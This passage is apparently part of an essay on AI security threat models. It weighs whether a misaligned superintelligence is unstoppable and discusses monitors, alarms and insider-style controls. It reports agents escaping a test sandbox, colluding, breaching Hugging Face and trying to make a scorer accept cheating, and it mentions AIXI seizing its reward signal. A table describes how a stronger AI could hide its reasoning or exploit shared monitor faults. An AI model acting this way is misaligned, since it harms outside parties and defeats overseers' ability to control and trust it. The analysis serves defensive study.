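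Widespread searching for software flaws could also weaken intelligence agencies, because others may find and fix the zero-days they have been saving. If an agency holds 20, and someone else has a 5% chance per year of finding each one, the agency loses one a year on average. If AI raises that chance to 50%, it loses ten. IAPS expects that states with enough computing power could respond by searching a particular target's software for new flaws whenever they need them.

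## Whether a misaligned AI belongs in the top tier

A person intended each of the attacks described so far, even when AI did most of the work. An AI system could also attack against its developers' wishes. Some AI safety researchers think nobody could stop such a system if it were capable enough, which would make it the extreme case of claim B, that no defense is enough against an intelligence agency.

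*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, distinguishes misuse from misalignment. In misuse, the adversary is a user who tells an AI to cause harm that the developer doesn't want, as the hackers in Mexico and Ethiopia did. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a harmful bias that the system picked up in training. Vetting users helps against misuse but not against a misaligned AI working for an honest user. The two can combine, for example if a misaligned AI recruited a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company.

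### A third kind of security

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from a website that explained AI safety ideas, directly compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) with governments. It starts from Bruce Schneier's remark that some cryptography will stop a kid sister from reading someone's files and some will stop major governments. This is close to Mickens's split, but Schneier was introducing a book about how to stop the governments. According to the page, cryptography can do this at great expense, and a government that can't read the files over the internet then has to pay somebody to break into the owner's apartment.

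Arbital then adds a third kind of security, which would prevent superintelligences from getting what they want, and calls it "unobtainable." In Mickens's terms, Arbital rejects claim B for intelligence agencies but accepts it for superintelligence. This is an interpretation, because Arbital builds on Schneier's remark, not the Mossad joke.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning intelligence agencies. Its 2025 statement, *The Problem*, compares people facing a superintelligence to chess players facing a top chess program, and to an 11th-century army facing a modern one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene.

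### Flaws that nobody foresaw

The argument depends on how much easier it is to find a flaw by searching than by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, explains this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, hitting one of them would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, but someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

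Arbital gives an example of a flaw that a system's designer would probably miss. A machine in a fortress performs a dangerous action if it receives a 20-character password. Its builder has proved that it answers every wrong guess with "Nope" and nothing else, but the proof doesn't cover how long the answer takes. The machine checks one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. If there are 64 possible characters, guessing the whole password at once could take up to about 10³⁶ attempts. Guessing one character at a time takes at most 1,280. Repeating each guess 1,000 times to measure the tiny delays brings the total to about 1.3 million.

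Security professionals know about timing attacks and routinely prevent them. MIRI worries about similar flaws that no human has discovered. It writes that people could anticipate a hundred ways for a superintelligence to attack and still miss most of its options. A superintelligence could also prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

This is a good argument that nobody could prove an ordinary safeguard sufficient, but it doesn't show that every system has a flaw to find. As Yudkowsky also points out, if a system has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter how much cleverer the attacker is. Such a system is hard to build, particularly when people have to work with it, since they can be deceived or persuaded.

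### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Yudkowsky divides the skill of building secure systems into two parts. The first, "ordinary paranoia," means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper part, which the dialogue tentatively calls "deep security," means reducing the number of assumptions the system's safety depends on.

Password storage shows the difference. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. They might then encrypt that key too, and continue until there are seven hidden keys. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance of a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk, the attacker has at least a 5% chance of getting every key, however many there are. The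 deeper solution is to stop relying on the file staying secret, by storing only a hash of each password. A hash is a scrambled version that the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the password.

In the dialogue, the philanthropist objects that real break-ins are more likely to come from somebody choosing "password" as a password. The professional replies, "You have to do both," rejecting claim D (that people should do the basics and stop), at least for anyone whose system has to withstand a government.

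Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. It would be safer for a system to pause after a certain amount of improvement and wait for approval than for a developer to watch it and plan to press a stop button if it suddenly became dangerous. Relying on the button assumes that people can react faster than the system improves. More fundamentally, developers should not build a system that is looking for a way to harm them and then rely on it not finding one.

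Arbital's test is whether the AI would harm people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its developers have built the wrong AI, even if it is currently too weak to hurt anyone. The first line of defense should be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm. Keeping the AI in a bunker might be a sensible extra precaution.

There is less agreement about what this means in practice. A commenter on the Arbital page accepts that developers should expect a powerful system to pursue its goal extremely well, but considers it much more speculative that training will produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter also points out that working on exotic failures leaves less time for more likely ones, such as a safety method that makes AI a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter thinks researchers should first find methods that might work at all and then examine them with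 a security mindset, much as early cryptographers had to invent usable codes before perfecting them.

The basics are also harder to identify here than for passwords. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky contrasts a simple internet-connected system, whose builders can look up how others protect theirs, with one so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices.

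### How an AI differs from an agency

A developer decides whether to build an AI, how to train it and what to connect it to, but a person worried about the Mossad can't stop it from existing or retrain it. Arbital notes that its main rule, to avoid having a superhuman opponent in the first place, has no strong counterpart in ordinary computer security.

Developers have imperfect influence over their AI systems, however. MIRI argues that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and that training rewards good behavior without reliably producing good goals. Each developer also controls only its own systems. If one company refrains from building a dangerous AI and another builds one, the careful company and everyone else face an opponent they had no part in creating, much as they would with an intelligence agency.

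An intelligence agency usually starts outside a company's systems, whereas an AI that works for the company already has access to some of them. This access puts even a fairly weak AI in a stronger position than an outside criminal with the same skills. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI with such access like an untrusted insider, by limiting what it can reach, keeping logs and looking for unusual behavior.

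Human insiders are a useful comparison, but a company has more power over an AI than over its staff. It can give the AI access to one task at a time, test it in thousands of situations and examine a copy. But copies of one model may share faults. Suppose two reviewers must both approve an action, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a harmful one. If their judgments are independent, the chance that both approve it is 0.04%. If they are copies of a model that always makes the same decision, the chance is still 2%. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that a misaligned AI monitor might choose not to report another AI.

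The top tier also doesn't fit the systems that come before a superintelligence. Shah and colleagues expect AI ability to rise without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into it. They therefore plan for what could arise over the next several steps rather than trying to withstand an arbitrarily capable AI. They focus on systems about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work, and leave new risks from superintelligence to future research.

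Gradual progress doesn't guarantee developers much time to respond. If AI took over most of the research and cut the time between steps from a year to a month, ten steps would take ten months instead of ten years. Developers could still test their defenses at each step but would have only a month to repair them.

MIRI objects that the AI's situation could change suddenly even if its ability doesn't. A system that can't seize power has good reason to behave well, so tests of that system don't show what it would do if it could. Developers couldn't learn from the first failure if it killed everyone. This is the main disagreement between MIRI and Google DeepMind, and gradual improvement on benchmarks can't settle it.

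### Barak's argument for alarms

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more optimistic. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that lessons from today's models will carry over. He also quotes a former colleague as saying that alarms, not locks, keep houses from being burgled. An attacker can keep trying a lock until one attempt works, but has to avoid setting off an alarm on every attempt.

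The effect can be large. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and an attacker can try forever. Success is then practically certain. Now suppose each attempt also has a chance of being the one that gets the attacker caught and stopped for good:

chance of eventual success = s ÷ (s + d)

Here s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that it ends in capture. With s at 1% and d at 2%, the attacker eventually succeeds 33% of the time. If d rises to 10% and s stays at 1%, that falls to 9%.

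Barak mostly discusses people who misuse AI, and critics replied that these people are a small part of the danger. But the argument also applies to a misaligned AI. One critic added that detection is also valuable because catching an AI misbehaving would be strong evidence that could persuade companies and governments to change course.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and make no visible attempt until it could win. In that case, d would be close to zero and s close to one, so the formula is useful only for an AI that sometimes makes mistakes or acts too early. Many systems before superintelligence will probably do so, but that is no reason to expect an alarm to stop a superintelligence.

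### Could people survive an unaligned superintelligence?

Barak also disputes that one misaligned superintelligence would necessarily be fatal. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear weapons and, in Barak's view, an extremely misaligned leader. Two hundred years ago, a country with its technology might have ruled the world, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. On this argument, the danger depends on how powerful the AI is compared with its opponents. Barak agrees that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy them.

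Treating computing power as a rough measure of intelligence makes the condition clearer. If defenders need r times as much computing power as the attackers, and can use everything that the attackers don't have, the largest share that misaligned systems can safely hold is:

1 ÷ (1 + r)

The limit is about 9% at r = 10 and about 1% at r = 100. The real limits would be lower because most computing power goes to ordinary business rather than defense. Barak's argument therefore requires nearly all the most powerful systems to be on people's side, unless defense is about as easy as attack.

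Critics doubt that this will happen. Companies may train their systems in similar ways and make the same mistakes, so the systems could all be misaligned at once. Power may also become concentrated in one or two projects. Barak thinks companies will have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because nobody wants an unreliable AI. The objection is that an AI with bad long-term goals might be extremely helpful until it had enough power, so customers couldn't tell it from an aligned one.

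Another reply is that even if aligned systems were in the majority, as they might be, they would have to defend against many new weapons in a short time. If AI compressed a century of technology into five years, and defenders had a 90% chance of coping with each of five potentially catastrophic inventions, they would have only a 59% chance of coping with all five. Barak answered that attackers don't have an unlimited advantage and that killing 99% of people is much harder than killing 90%, though he concedes that surviving an attack that kills 90% is not very reassuring.

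Barak has shown that a superintelligence is not necessarily unstoppable. Whether people could stop one depends on who else has comparable AI and whether that AI can be trusted. No company can establish either of these by securing its own network.

### What AI agents did in 2026

A July 2026 incident provides evidence about misbehaving AI systems at an intermediate level. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside parties' systems.

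*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, describes what two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist learned during six days at OpenAI. According to METR (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) says in the same report that they spent days trying to make the test's scoring system accept cheating. They weren't trying to steal money or take over the company.

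Their aim resembles a problem that Arbital describes in AIXI, a theoretical design for an AI that maximizes a reward signal. AIXI's inventor expected the AI's creators to control it through that signal. A student pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The OpenAI agents did something much more limited, but they too targeted the measurement instead of doing the task honestly. The theorists' habit of looking for such shortcuts was useful long before any AI could break into a company.

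The incident also shows how much developers shape their opponent, because the qualities that make a model useful for work also make it a more dangerous intruder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was a research prototype never meant for release. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of it as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work," with collaboration between agents among the abilities the company was trying to improve.

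*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, in the version posted for discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. So one agent might sometimes catch another's misbehavior, but this isn't a reliable safeguard, since hundreds of agents joined in.

Defenders had a chance to intervene. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. According to CyberScoop, the attack on Hugging Face came after evaluations resumed on July 7. Failures to respond make detection much less useful. If staff act on only one alert in ten, a 10% chance of detecting each attempt reduces the effective value of d in the formula above to 1%, and the attacker's eventual chance of success rises from 9% to 50%.

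These agents were better than an ordinary attacker at getting past isolation, but they left enough records for investigators to reconstruct much of what they did. The investigators had limited time and worked under terms set by OpenAI, which one LessWrong commenter called far too restrictive. They say that, apart from the removals they list, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

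According to METR, agents at Anthropic have also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

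### Two opposite mistakes

Treating present systems as if they were already superintelligent would be a mistake. This kind of security nihilism would lead developers to neglect measures that can work. The OpenAI agents didn't defeat the alarm on June 27, and better rules about when to stop a test might have prevented the later attack.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a measure that stops today's systems will stop much stronger ones. For most technologies, Shah and colleagues favor releasing a product in stages, watching for problems and fixing them, but they consider this insufficient for harms so severe that even the first would be unacceptable. Success against weak systems can also make developers overconfident if they don't ask why a measure worked.

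Yudkowsky's idea of looking for assumptions is helpful here:

| Measure | What it assumes about the AI | How a stronger AI could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agents' messages and reasoning | It reveals its plans in what it writes | Hide or disguise them |
| Having people check its work | They can tell good work from bad | Produce work they can't judge |
| Using another AI as a monitor | The monitor will report what it sees | Exploit a fault that both systems share |
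| Cutting off access it doesn't need | It can't get around the restriction | Find an unknown flaw or persuade someone to help |

The last measure depends least on the AI's honesty, so it is likely to stay useful longer. But even RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand operations by about 1,000 skilled people, and it can't simply be extended to an opponent that finds flaws no person would think of.

Present AI systems are best treated as intermediate attackers with some of an insider's access. A misaligned superintelligence could belong in the top tier, or above it, but that wouldn't justify doing nothing. The company in the earlier break-even example had no reason to buy a defense that an agency would always defeat, and it could not change how often the agency attacked. An AI developer, however, can prevent every attack by its own system by not building it. Because one developer's restraint would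 not stop the others, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" that could halt dangerous projects everywhere.
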